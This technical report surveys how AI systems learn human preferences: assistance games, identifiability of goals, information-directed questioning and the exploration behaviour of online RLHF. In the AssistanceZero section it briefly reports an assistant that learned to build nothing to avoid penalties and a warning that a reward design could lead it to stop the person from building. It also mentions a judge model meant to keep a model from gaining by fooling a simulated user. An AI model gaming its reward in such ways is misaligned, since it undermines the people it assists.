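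The system here follows certainty equivalence and never probes. Unlike the assistant with formal and casual replies, it can't settle permanently on a serious error, because the person shows the better action even though the system didn't take it. A user who wrote out a casual reply after receiving a formal one would have corrected that assistant in the same way. This protection depends on the person noticing losses above ε. Amin and colleagues suggest that a loss the person fails to notice shouldn't count as a mistake.

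They also considered a learner that can set each task's known reward but can't change the environment. If some combination of the unknown values contributes equally to every available option, no demonstration can reveal it. Otherwise, the guaranteed accuracy depends on how much the options vary in the direction where they vary least. This minimum variation plays much the same role as the smallest eigenvalue in the music player example.

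When the person demonstrates a single run instead of a complete policy, the run should start where the system went wrong, because a run from the usual start might never get there. Single runs are noisy, so the system has to average over batches of them. This multiplies the limit on the number of mistakes by about 1/ε², which is 10,000 for ε = 0.01.

### Goals and errors of planning

All these results depend on an assumption about how the person plans, such as optimal choice or a known kind of noise. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what can be inferred from behaviour without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Any reward function can then account for any behaviour, because the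 planner could ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless.

Choosing tasks doesn't solve this problem. In the two-room example, the person stops choosing B when the extra walk reaches 3.3 minutes. The person may judge walks correctly and have a d of 3.3, or may have a d of 6.6 and expect every walk to be twice as unpleasant as it turns out to be. These two possible people would make the same choice in every layout, but when B is 5 minutes further away, the first would be better off in A and the second in B. Asking what the person would pay for B might point to 6.6, which would reveal an inconsistency, but the choices alone wouldn't show which answer was the mistake.

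Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that here this favours absurd ones. Given a description of what a person does, a very short program can turn it into any of three explanations:

- The person values nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
- The person values everything except what they do, and gets it wrong every time.

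A realistic explanation also has to specify the person's biases, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate or wine, so it is likely to be more complex than the three absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this based on arguments about human psychology. They prove formally that the absurd explanations are simple, but the proof assumes a reasonable programming language, and "reasonable" has no agreed definition. They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward fits equally well at about the same complexity, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

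Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which goals are likely. People routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share assumptions of this kind. A system might need only a few of them and could learn the rest from data. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it promising to start with a nearly rational planner and adjust it to fit a person's systematic errors. But they warn that a wrong model of what people want can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. The repeated protocol treats every demonstration as optimal, which is a strong normative assumption. If the person overestimates walks, the system will learn from the corrections to do the same.

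Another possible reply is that many apparent errors are sensible ways of using limited time and mental effort. If so, fewer planners are plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that applying this idea seems extremely difficult, and that it assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution, an assumption they reject.

The test that Skalse and colleagues proposed suggests a narrower reply. If the system only has to do what the person would have done, it doesn't need to separate the person's goals from their errors, because every explanation that fits predicts the same behaviour. The objection matters when the system is supposed to do better than the person, for example by choosing B for someone who overestimates the walk.

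## An assistant that acts to find out what a person wants

In repeated inverse reinforcement learning, the person corrects the system after serious mistakes, and the system never acts to learn. An assistant that works alongside someone can also ask a question, try something small and watch the reaction, or start with the part of the job that is the same whatever the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this situation a standard mathematical form, now usually called an assistance game.

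### One reward function for two players

An assistance game has two players, a person and a machine, who act in the same environment and see each other's actions. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the machine starts with only a probability distribution over it. The machine aims to increase the person's reward rather than copy the person's goals, so a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should help that person get coffee, rather than try to get coffee for itself.

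The rules don't require the person to teach or the machine to learn, but teaching and learning can both raise the shared reward. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors, the person first makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely at the start.

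Suppose θ is 0.49. A person who ignores the machine makes two staples, worth 1.02. The machine infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the pair is worth only 1, but the machine infers that the person values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1 from the machine's output. Under the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). Averaged over all values of θ, this raises the total only from 69.0 to 69.3, but that is almost all the gain possible even if the machine knew θ.

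Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well, even when these earn less reward. They tested such demonstrations in a navigation task where a simulated person steered a robot for the first half and the robot then acted alone. An expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, while a teaching demonstration also visited other good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot had lower regret after the teaching demonstrations.

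### A decision problem with a hidden goal

Now suppose the machine has a fixed model of the person, which gives the probability of each action a in each state s for every possible θ. The person then becomes part of the machine's environment, and θ becomes a part of the state that the machine can't see. Computer scientists call this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The machine's belief b(θ) summarises everything it has learned so far. When the person acts, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each θ by the probability of that action,

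b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(a | s, θ),

and the machine chooses the action that maximises the expected value of

reward now + γV(s′, b′),

where V is the best expected future reward from the next state and belief, and γ is the discount factor. This is Feldbaum's recursion with rewards in place of costs. The machine's action helps determine the next state, which affects what the person does and how much the person's behaviour reveals. An optimal policy is therefore a dual controller, although Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors did not use the term.

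Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proved that finding the best pair of policies is still a POMDP when the person can also choose how to teach. It has one hidden state for each combination of a state and a value of θ, and the machine needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. The reduced problem can still be very hard to solve. The reduction also assumes that the two players can agree on a plan in advance, which they call clearly infeasible in reality.

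Certainty equivalence holds again once the person can provide no more information. In the office supplies example, the machine acts last, so it does best by treating its average estimate of θ as the truth.

### Questions that can wait

Many systems first learn a reward function and then maximise it. Rohin Shah and co-authors compared this approach with assistance in a 2020 paper, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, which Shah later explained on the podcast TalkRL. In one of their examples, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice without knowing whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. Alice is at the office, and the crust is the same for all three pies.

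Suppose the right pie is worth 10 points and a wrong one nothing, and the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that Alice wants apple. Calling her at work subtracts 5 points, asking her at home subtracts 1, and waiting until she gets home to start the crust subtracts 2 because dinner is late.

| Plan | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Guess apple | 6 |
| Call Alice at the office, then bake | 5 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then start the crust | 7 |
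| Make the crust, ask when Alice gets home, then add the filling | 9 |

A robot that must finish learning before it acts can't use the last plan, because that plan mixes learning with acting and relies on an answer the robot doesn't have yet.

An assistant also has a reason not to ask some questions. If the kitchen contains only apples, every answer leads to the same pie, so asking about the filling would waste a point. Shah's example is a household robot that asks where its owner would like to hide if Martians landed. The answer is part of the owner's reward function, so a system that only tries to learn that function might well ask. An assistant would wait to ask until a landing seemed likely. An assistant can also learn from what someone is doing and help right away, for example by fetching a mixing bowl when it sees the person collecting ingredients.

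Shah and his co-authors treat learning first and acting later as a special case of assistance, in which all the communication happens in the first phase. An optimal assistant therefore can't do worse than an optimal system that learns first, given the same model of the person. However, this result compares ideal agents, and Shah said the paper does not consider how to build such an agent in practice.

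### Probing inside a driving plan

*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) applies dual control to robots and cars that move among people. This isn't an assistance game, because the car optimises its own objective instead of the other driver's reward, but it faces the same kind of hidden state. The paper distinguishes explicit dual control, which adds a reward for gathering information, from implicit dual control, which approximates the full recursion and lets probing follow from it.

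A simple merge shows the difference. Suppose a car could merge in front of a driver who is equally likely to make room or not. Staying behind carries a penalty of 6. Merging carries no penalty if the driver makes room and a penalty of 20 otherwise, for an average of 10. The car can first edge towards the lane, at a penalty of 1, and the driver's reaction will show whether they will make room.

If the planner accounts for this future knowledge, it predicts that the car will merge half the time and otherwise stay behind. The expected cost of edging is then 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4, less than the cost of 6 for staying behind, so the car edges over. If the planner keeps its belief at 50% throughout the plan, it predicts that the car will stay behind whatever the driver does. The calculated cost of edging is then 7, so the car stays behind. It may still learn from what it observes, but this learning is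 accidental in Tse's sense.

An explicit method could solve this with a bonus of 2 points for settling the question, which lowers the apparent cost of edging from 7 to 5. But suppose the car is about to turn off the road, so staying behind costs only 0.5. The bonus then lowers the apparent cost of edging from 1.5 to −0.5, and the car bothers the driver for no good reason. The implicit planner stays where it is, because it calculates that edging would cost 1.25, which is more than 0.5.

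Hu and Fisac's implicit planner works as follows.

1. It models the driver's action as a weighted mix of standard behaviours, such as those of a focused and a distracted driver. The weights are unknown, and so is the driver's "mode", such as a preference for the left or right lane. Within each behaviour, the driver is exponentially likelier to choose actions with a higher value.
2. Its belief consists of a probability for each mode and a Gaussian distribution over the weights. Exact updates would not stay Gaussian, so the planner approximates the driver's possible actions by a Gaussian centred on the most rational one.
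3. It builds a scenario tree, which branches over a few sampled modes, weights and disturbances. Each node contains a predicted state and the belief the car would have if it got there.
4. It updates these beliefs inside the tree. Since the driver reacts to the car, a change in the car's planned actions changes the predicted observations, the later beliefs and the probabilities of the branches.
5. After a few steps, it stops branching and no longer models further learning, because the number of branches grows exponentially. One illustrated tree has two branching steps followed by four without branching.
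6. It optimises the whole tree, carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again.

The planner needs no information bonus because it can choose different later actions in different branches. A probe lowers the expected loss of the tree if it leads to better choices later.

Hu and Fisac compared this planner with four others in simulated driving. One added an information bonus, one used a scenario tree without learning inside it, one followed certainty equivalence, and one inferred which strategy the driver was following and adapted to it. They ran each planner 100 times at each setting. The two dual controllers, this planner and the one with the information bonus, both had low collision rates, but this planner had a consistently lower driving cost. Even at its least cautious settings, it collided in fewer than 15% of trials, though that rate would be far too high on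 a real road.

In one run, the implicit controller overtook safely within six seconds. The certainty-equivalent planner manoeuvred unsafely, and the strategy-inferring planner was still stuck behind the driver after ten seconds because it hadn't learned that the driver would make room. In another run, the driver's preferred lane changed after six seconds, and all three non-dual planners collided. The implicit controller had already approached along the centre of the road, which revealed more about the driver and left it space to turn away.

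| Planner | Seconds per decision, one person | Seconds per decision, three people |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Scenario tree without learning | 0.18 | 1.37 |
| Explicit dual control | 0.48 | 4.17 |
| Implicit dual control | 0.48 | 4.03 |
| Strategy inference | 1.92 | 19.3 |

The implicit controller, running on a desktop computer, was too slow to keep up with the simulation's 0.2-second steps in real time, even with only one other driver. The simulated drivers came from the same kind of game-theoretic model that the planner used to predict them. The experiments therefore show what probing can gain when the planner's model of the driver is about right, but don't test what happens when it is badly wrong.

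### What a question costs

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors assumed that both players know how the environment works. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) dropped this assumption and added a penalty for every question the agent asks. In its bandit alignment problem, the agent must learn both what its actions do and what the person thinks of the results.

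In each round, the agent either tries one of several options or asks the person about one. Trying an option gives outcome 1 with an unknown probability φ and outcome 0 otherwise. The person values outcome 1 at θ and outcome 0 at 1 − θ, so the option's average reward is

φθ + (1 − φ)(1 − θ).

If φ is 0.9, for instance, the option is worth 0.82 to someone with a θ of 0.9 but only 0.18 to someone with a θ of 0.1. The agent loses one point for each question it asks, and the answer is yes with probability θ. The agent sees outcomes and answers but never the reward.

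Several common strategies have regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds T. An agent that asks on a fixed schedule, say once every 100 rounds, keeps asking forever, and each question adds regret even after the answers have stopped being useful. An agent that explores for a fixed time and then stops may settle on the wrong option and never correct the mistake.

Posterior sampling, which helped the florist escape a false belief, fails completely here. Asking a question loses a point and never earns any, so it isn't the best action under any hypothesis the agent might draw. The agent therefore never asks, learns nothing about the person, and always chooses among the options at random. Posterior sampling did try the florist's bids because they could bring in revenue as well as information.

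Jeon and Van Roy instead recommend information-directed sampling, which chooses the mix of actions that minimises

(expected regret this round)² / information gained this round.

Suppose asking a question provides 0.2 units of information but loses 1.5 more points than trying the option that currently looks best. The table below shows how often the agent would ask in three situations.

| Expected regret from trying the option | Information from trying it | Share of rounds with a question |
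|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 11% |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 0% |

The agent asks more often when ordinary actions no longer teach it much, and stops when there is little left to gain.

They proved that regret under this rule grows no faster than T^(3/4), up to a logarithmic factor. The constants are so large that, with 16 options, the bound falls below the worst possible loss of two points a round only after about a billion rounds. Regret was much lower in simulations, growing roughly as √T over ten random problems with 16 options. In the same problems, agents that first tried every action and question 100 or 500 times still often missed the best option.

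### An assistance game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with about ten or twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Correctly placing or removing a block earns a point, and doing so incorrectly loses one.

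They first trained the assistant against a fixed model of the person, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. The assistant learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong, so doing nothing was the easiest way to avoid losing points. The reward was also very noisy because it depended on the person's actions as well as the assistant's.

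AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on it. A neural network takes the history of the game as input and predicts which type of block the plan has at each location, the person's next action and the future reward. A search algorithm then uses these predictions to simulate possible continuations. Since each simulated human action becomes part of the history, the predicted goal can change during the search, much as the belief does in Hu and Fisac's scenario tree. This comparison is an inference. The assistant can't ask questions in words, because it can only build, remove blocks, move or wait.

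The table shows the results with a simulated person and houses the assistant had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues got the best PPO version partly by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building.

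They then trained an assistant with a more realistic model of the person and tested it with 16 people. Each participant built the same house alone and with three assistants. Participants rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for a network trained to imitate one. They needed significantly fewer building actions with it than alone. Some were impressed that the assistant removed the other wrong blocks after they had removed one or two. The study didn't compare it with an RLHF-trained assistant, because the usual RLHF methods don't fit this game well.

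Laidlaw and his co-authors suggest training language models in the same way, with chat messages as actions and a task that only the simulated user knows. The model would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions. A second language model would judge the result against the task description, so the model being trained would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user.

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find the best policy. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, in which the two players learn to work together over many rounds. The researchers measure performance by "assistance regret", the gap between the players' reward and the reward from the best pair of policies in hindsight. Finding that pair is computationally intractable in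 general, so provably efficient methods have to exploit special structure in the game.

### When the model of the person is wrong

All these methods interpret behaviour through a model of how people respond, and the same action can mean different things under different models. In the office supplies example, if the person ignores the machine, two staples mean that θ is below one half, so the machine's best estimate is 1/4. If the person uses staples to signal that θ is below one third, the best estimate is 1/6. The machine therefore needs to know the person's whole policy, including what they would have done for other values of θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this dependence a distinctive feature of assistance games.

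A wrong model can also stop an assistant from asking questions. Suppose the assistant must choose between two options that are equally likely to be right. Choosing the right one earns 1 point, and each question subtracts 0.05. The person names the right option 80% of the time, and errors are independent from one answer to the next. If the assistant knows this, its best plan is to ask until the person has named one option two more times than the other, then choose that option. This takes about three questions on average, and the final choice is right 94% of the time.

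If the assistant assumes that the person is right 99% of the time, it stops after one question because a second no longer seems worth asking. It then expects to be right 99% of the time but is right only 80% of the time. The average loss is small in this case, about 0.04 points, but the assistant has stopped collecting the answers that could reveal its mistake. More questions would help only with random slips. If the person consistently misjudges one of the options, every answer may repeat the error.

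Assuming too little rationality is also harmful. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors varied how rational their robot assumed the person to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate value. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that assumes perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many reward functions that share the same best path, even if the person tries to teach it.

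In a larger-scale study, AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and his co-authors trained an assistant with each of eight models of the person and tested each assistant with all eight models. Two of the models chose actions almost purely to maximise reward. They completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%, and they predicted real people's actions poorly. The assistants trained with these two models performed worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of recorded human play, even though the recordings covered only 18 games by five people. Real people tested only the chosen assistant, in a later study, so the eight models were compared only in simulation.

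An assistant can make some errors by assuming that people already know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who is still discovering which options they like. Someone who orders an unfamiliar dish may only be finding out whether they like it, but an assistant that assumes they already know would count the order as evidence that they like it.

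An assistant can also mistake a means for an end. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state example. The states can be pictured as staying at home, worth 0 an hour; standing in a queue, worth −1; and attending a concert, worth 20. If a queue opens in 1% of the hours at home, and an hour in it leads to an hour at the concert and then home again, joining every queue earns about 0.19 an hour on average. An observer who sees the person choose the queue over staying at home may conclude that queuing itself is worth 1 an hour. By that estimate, standing in the queue forever would earn 1 an hour, and going to concerts only about 0.21. An assistant that trusted the estimate would keep the person in the queue, where each hour is actually worth −1.

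Something similar happened in an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a system learned a reward function from people's choices between short clips of play. The resulting player climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed at the top. Van Roy describes a model of choice that counts both the reward within a clip and the value of the situation at its end, so the system can learn the two separately. Van Roy also recommends that systems keep learning about the reward while they act, and ask when uncertainty about it creates a large risk.

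Even if the system asks, it still needs a model to interpret the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a person's behaviour does not reveal their goal without some assumptions about how they plan.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues propose helping a person without inferring a goal, by increasing the person's "empowerment", roughly the range of outcomes the person can bring about. They point out that inference can fail if the model of the person or the list of possible goals is wrong. In their example, a robot that infers a goal wrongly concludes that someone wants to go through door B. A robot that increases empowerment would open doors B and C, but not door A, which is too small for the person, or door D, which leads to the same place as C.

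## A language model retrained greedily on preferences over its own answers

The assistants in the last section chose some actions partly to gain information. The usual way of training a language model on people's preferences involves no such planning.

### One round of online RLHF

In online RLHF, people judge answers from the model that is being trained. Each round has four steps.

1. The system takes a prompt and samples two answers to it, usually both from the current policy.
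2. A person picks the better answer, and the system adds the comparison to its records.
3. The system refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, usually by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model.
4. It switches to the policy that would be best if the fitted reward model were true, given the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

Some systems merge the last two steps. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy's probabilities directly and treats them as an implicit reward model. Kang (2026) points out in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that, with exact optimisation, this produces the same sequence of policies as keeping the steps separate.

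Theorists call the update greedy because it makes no allowance for uncertainty, although the policy still chooses its answers at random. In this report's terms, the update is certainty equivalence, which left one assistant sending formal replies forever and one shop charging 4. A language model could get stuck in the same way. If an answer loses an early comparison, its estimated reward falls and the policy gives it less often, so it appears in fewer later comparisons.

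Even so, collecting comparisons throughout training has long looked better than collecting them all at the start. Paul Christiano and co-authors tried both in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) and found that early comparisons alone worked worse. In the video game *Pong*, an agent trained that way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. The early comparisons did not cover the situations the agent reached later.

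### Why the penalty keeps the policy random

The explanation for greedy updating's success begins with step 4. Write π₀ for the reference policy and R for the fitted reward. The new policy π maximises

expected reward − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π₀),

where a larger η means a weaker penalty. The solution is

π_R(a) = π₀(a) exp(ηR(a)) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(ηR(a)) over the reference policy's answers. To check this, solve the formula for R(a) and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

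(1/η) log Z − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_R).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only if π equals π_R.

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then exp(ηR(a)) lies between 1 and exp(η), and so does Z, because it is an average of such numbers. The ratio exp(ηR(a))/Z therefore lies between exp(−η) and exp(η), so every policy that is optimal for some reward function keeps each answer's probability within a factor of exp(η) of its probability under the reference policy. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds its analysis on this fact. The bound holds even when the reward function is wrong, so a mistaken reward model can make a good answer rarer by at most a factor of exp(η).

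Suppose the reference policy of the assistant with formal and casual replies uses each style half the time, and an early disapproval has led the assistant to the false hypothesis that approval rates are 0.6 for formal replies and 0.4 for casual ones. Because of the penalty, it still sends casual replies in a fraction 1/(1 + exp(0.2η)) of rounds. Three approvals of casual replies are then enough to overturn the false hypothesis.

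| η | Casual replies under the false hypothesis | Approvals lost per round after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2.2 | 0.128 |
| 10 | 1 in 8.4 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 1 in 56 | 0.0007 |
| 50 | 1 in 22,000 | less than 0.000001 |
| 100 | 1 in 490 million | practically none |

At η = 10 the assistant typically recovers within a few dozen rounds. At η = 100 it would in practice be stuck, as it was without a penalty. The last column shows the drawback of the randomness, which is that an assistant that has learned the user likes casual replies still sends some formal ones.

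### From bounded ratios to logarithmic regret

Wu and colleagues proved that the regret of greedy updating is at most of order exp(η)·log T over T rounds. The bound also contains the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions and a measure of the candidates' complexity called the eluder dimension. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) later removed the eluder dimension from the bound. The proof, which is easiest to follow when people rate single answers, has three steps.

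1. The regret in one round is at most η times the average squared error of the fitted reward. A small error changes the policy only slightly, and near the optimum a slight change costs only its square.
2. This average is over the answers of a policy somewhere between the fitted and the optimal one, while the data came from earlier policies. All of them are within a factor exp(η) of the reference policy, so they are within exp(2η) of each other. The error where it matters is therefore at most exp(2η) times the error on the data.
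3. The average squared error on the data falls roughly as 1/t, and adding up 1/t over T rounds gives log T.

The linear regulator with a penalty on effort was limited to √T regret because following its best rule did not produce informative enough data. A penalised language model avoids that limit because its optimal policy is random and keeps producing different answers to compare. The link to the regulator is an inference, but both proofs depend on whether acting well also produces informative data.

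These theorems measure regret against the best penalised policy, which itself sometimes gives worse answers, so the approvals lost to that randomness don't count as regret. At η = 10, the greedy assistant loses about seven approvals in every 500 rounds after it has learned the truth, which is more than it would lose on average over an unlimited run with the reward bias √t. Developers may accept this loss because they want the penalty for other reasons, such as keeping the model's language fluent.

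Wu and colleagues also covered preferences that no single reward function can represent, such as cycles. The target is then a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat on average when the penalty applies to both. Its formula is the same, except that the reward for an answer becomes that answer's average chance of beating the policy's own answers. This chance also lies between 0 and 1, so the same limits hold.

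The weak point is the dependence on η. Wang and colleagues traced it through the earlier proof and found a factor of η·exp(2η) for Bradley–Terry preferences, which is larger than the exp(η) in the headline result. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual penalty weight, which corresponds to η between 10 and 100. With five candidate reward functions and a 5% chance of failure, Wang and colleagues' upper bound on the squared error drops below 1, the largest value the squared error can take, only after about 18,500 rounds at η = 1 and about three trillion at η = 10.

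Greedy updating can perform much better than these worst-case limits. In simulations at η = 1 with six possible answers, Wu and colleagues found that its regret grew about as slowly as with methods that add an exploration bonus, though it ended slightly higher. Wang and colleagues varied η from 0.5 to 2,000 in a problem with three prompts, three answers and five candidate reward functions. Over 5,000 rounds at small and moderate η, greedy updating had much lower regret than a method with a bonus. Its regret was higher than that method's at large η, where it could stay concentrated on inferior answers.

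### Learning only which answer is best

A developer may need the reward model only to select a single answer, in which case the top of the ranking matters and the rest of the penalised policy does not. Kang therefore measures "temperature-zero regret", the reward lost by giving the answer that the fitted reward model ranks first instead of the truly best one. The name refers to the temperature setting of language models, which controls how random their choices are. At temperature zero, a model always selects its most probable option.

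Kang draws all the answers in a comparison from the current policy and keeps the reference policy fixed. He proves that the total temperature-zero regret then stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds follow. The main condition is that, for every prompt, the best answer beats the second best by at least a fixed margin. A reward function that ranks a wrong answer first must then differ from the truth by more than a fixed amount, so it predicts comparisons between reference answers measurably worse than the truth does. Because the ratio is bounded, it also predicts comparisons between the current policy's answers worse, though possibly by much less. The probability that such a function still fits best falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite.

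The margin must hold for every reward function the learner considers, as well as for the true one. This excludes many ordinary classes, because if a reward model's weights can vary continuously from favouring one answer to favouring another, some values in between make the two answers tie. The limit is also very sensitive to η. By Kang's formula, it grows at least as fast as exp(8ηB) for pairs of answers, where B is the largest absolute value of a reward after subtracting its average under the reference policy. With B = 1, this factor is about 3,000 at η = 1 and 26 billion at η = 3.

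Kang's simulation went much better than that. It had six answers, a true margin of at least 0.27 and values of η from 1 to 3. Over 50 runs for each value, the regret per round was close to zero well before round 100, and the total regret levelled off. The method succeeded even though the class of fitted reward functions included one that ties all the answers and so did not meet the margin condition.

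### The reference policy as a source of excitation

The reference policy acts here much like the outside signal added to the regulator's input. It doesn't depend on what the system has learned, and the penalty carries some of its randomness into every later policy. Interpreting this as persistent excitation is an inference, although Wang and colleagues do say that the reference policy's randomness drives the exploration.

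Wu and colleagues' algorithm uses the reference policy more directly than the usual loop does, drawing one answer of each pair from it and the other from the current policy. An answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time therefore appears in at least 1% of comparisons, whatever the reward model predicts.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a common one with reference probability 0.99 and reward 0, and a rare one with reference probability 0.01 and reward 1. The rare answer has a 27% chance of losing their first comparison. If it loses, a maximum-likelihood fit to that single result reverses the two rewards. At η = 10, the retrained policy then produces the rare answer with a probability of about 4.6 in 10 million, close to the theoretical minimum of 4.5 in 10 million. If both answers in each later comparison come from the current policy, nearly every pair will be two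 copies of the common answer. Such a pair gives no information about which answer is better, so the system has to wait for a pair that contains both.

| η | Probability of the rare answer after the loss | Average wait, both answers from the current policy | Average wait, one answer from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0037 | 136 comparisons | 73 comparisons |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 995 | 95 |
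| 10 | 0.00000046 | 1.1 million | 100 |
| 20 | 0.00000000002 | 24 billion | 100 |

The penalty thus provides adequate excitation at η = 1 and almost no excitation at η = 10, while sampling directly from the reference policy works at any η. A real reward model shares what it learns across prompts, so comparisons on other prompts could correct the error sooner, but they could also spread it.

Drawing from the reference policy doesn't help much if that policy almost never gives the good answer. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that online DPO can then fail for a very long time. In their two-answer example, every policy up to round ½·exp(η/8) stays at least 1/8 of a point short of the optimum, with a probability that does not shrink as η grows. That is about two rounds at η = 12 but 134,000 at η = 100. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar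 delay in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* for a method that seeks a Nash equilibrium. With one sample per round and η = 100, the method can have a 95% probability of making no useful progress for about 900 million rounds. These results are consistent with logarithmic regret, because a regret bound whose constant is exponential in η allows a delay that is also exponential in η.

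Whether a missing answer matters also depends on η. Suppose the reference policy gives an answer once in a billion samples, and that answer is worth 1 while all others are worth 0. Pairs sampled from the reference policy would include it about once in 500 million comparisons. At η = 10, the best penalised policy would almost never give the answer, and missing it lowers the penalised objective by about two millionths of a point per round. At η = 100, the best penalised policy would give it almost every time, and missing it lowers the objective by 0.79 points per round. A strong penalty (small η) makes the reference policy's gaps harmless as measured by the penalised objective, but users might still want the missing answer.

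If the reference policy assigns an answer zero probability, no penalised policy ever produces it. People therefore never judge it, and its absence adds nothing to the regret because the benchmark excludes it too. Language models usually assign some probability to every possible text, so in practice the problem is answers too rare to appear during training.

The reference policy already supplies variety, and Kang's guarantee for a fixed set of comparisons between its answers avoids the loss from transferring errors between policies. Kim and colleagues explain that updating the sampling policy can still help by making later comparisons more informative. They measure coverage by a factor C, which is how much more informative the target policy's answers would be than the reference policy's, in the direction where the difference is largest. A learner restricted to reference answers needs on the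 order of C/ε² comparisons to reach an error of ε. A learner that samples from its latest policy needs a first batch of about C comparisons, but that batch brings its policy closer to the target, so the next batch is more informative.

Once the batches are large enough, the error falls exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. In an example with C = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and a distance of 7 between the reference and target parameters, the updated learner needs roughly 5,000 comparisons and the other 100,000, ignoring constants and some logarithms. Both still need more comparisons when coverage is poor at the start. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues propose drawing half the samples from a distribution designed in advance to be informative in every direction. Two rounds are then enough in their model, though the designer must know which features of an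 answer determine its reward.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) uses a related arrangement in which one player follows the greedy policy and its opponent samples from a separate policy that covers all the features. Regret grows roughly as η(log T)². The coverage requirement closely resembles persistent excitation, though this comparison is again an inference.

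### When the reference policy moves

All these guarantees assume a fixed reference policy, but developers sometimes replace it with the latest trained model. The limits on each answer's probability then compound. If the fitted rewards stay the same, ten updates at η = 1, each penalised for moving away from the previous policy, give the same result as one update at η = 10. The rare answer in the example would fall from 1% to 4.6 in 10 million, even though each step was small. Kim and colleagues show that repeating such updates indefinitely puts all the probability on the highest-reward answer, and they advise against doing so.

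*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies intermediate cases, where the new reference policy is a mixture of the current policy and a fixed one. It uses a version of preference training that maximises an answer's average chance of winning against sampled answers. If people's preferences follow a consistent order, fully replacing the reference policy with the current one in each round drives the policy to a single answer. Keeping some weight on the fixed policy prevents complete collapse, but the policy still becomes more concentrated as that weight falls, as η rises or as more of the compared answers come from the current policy.

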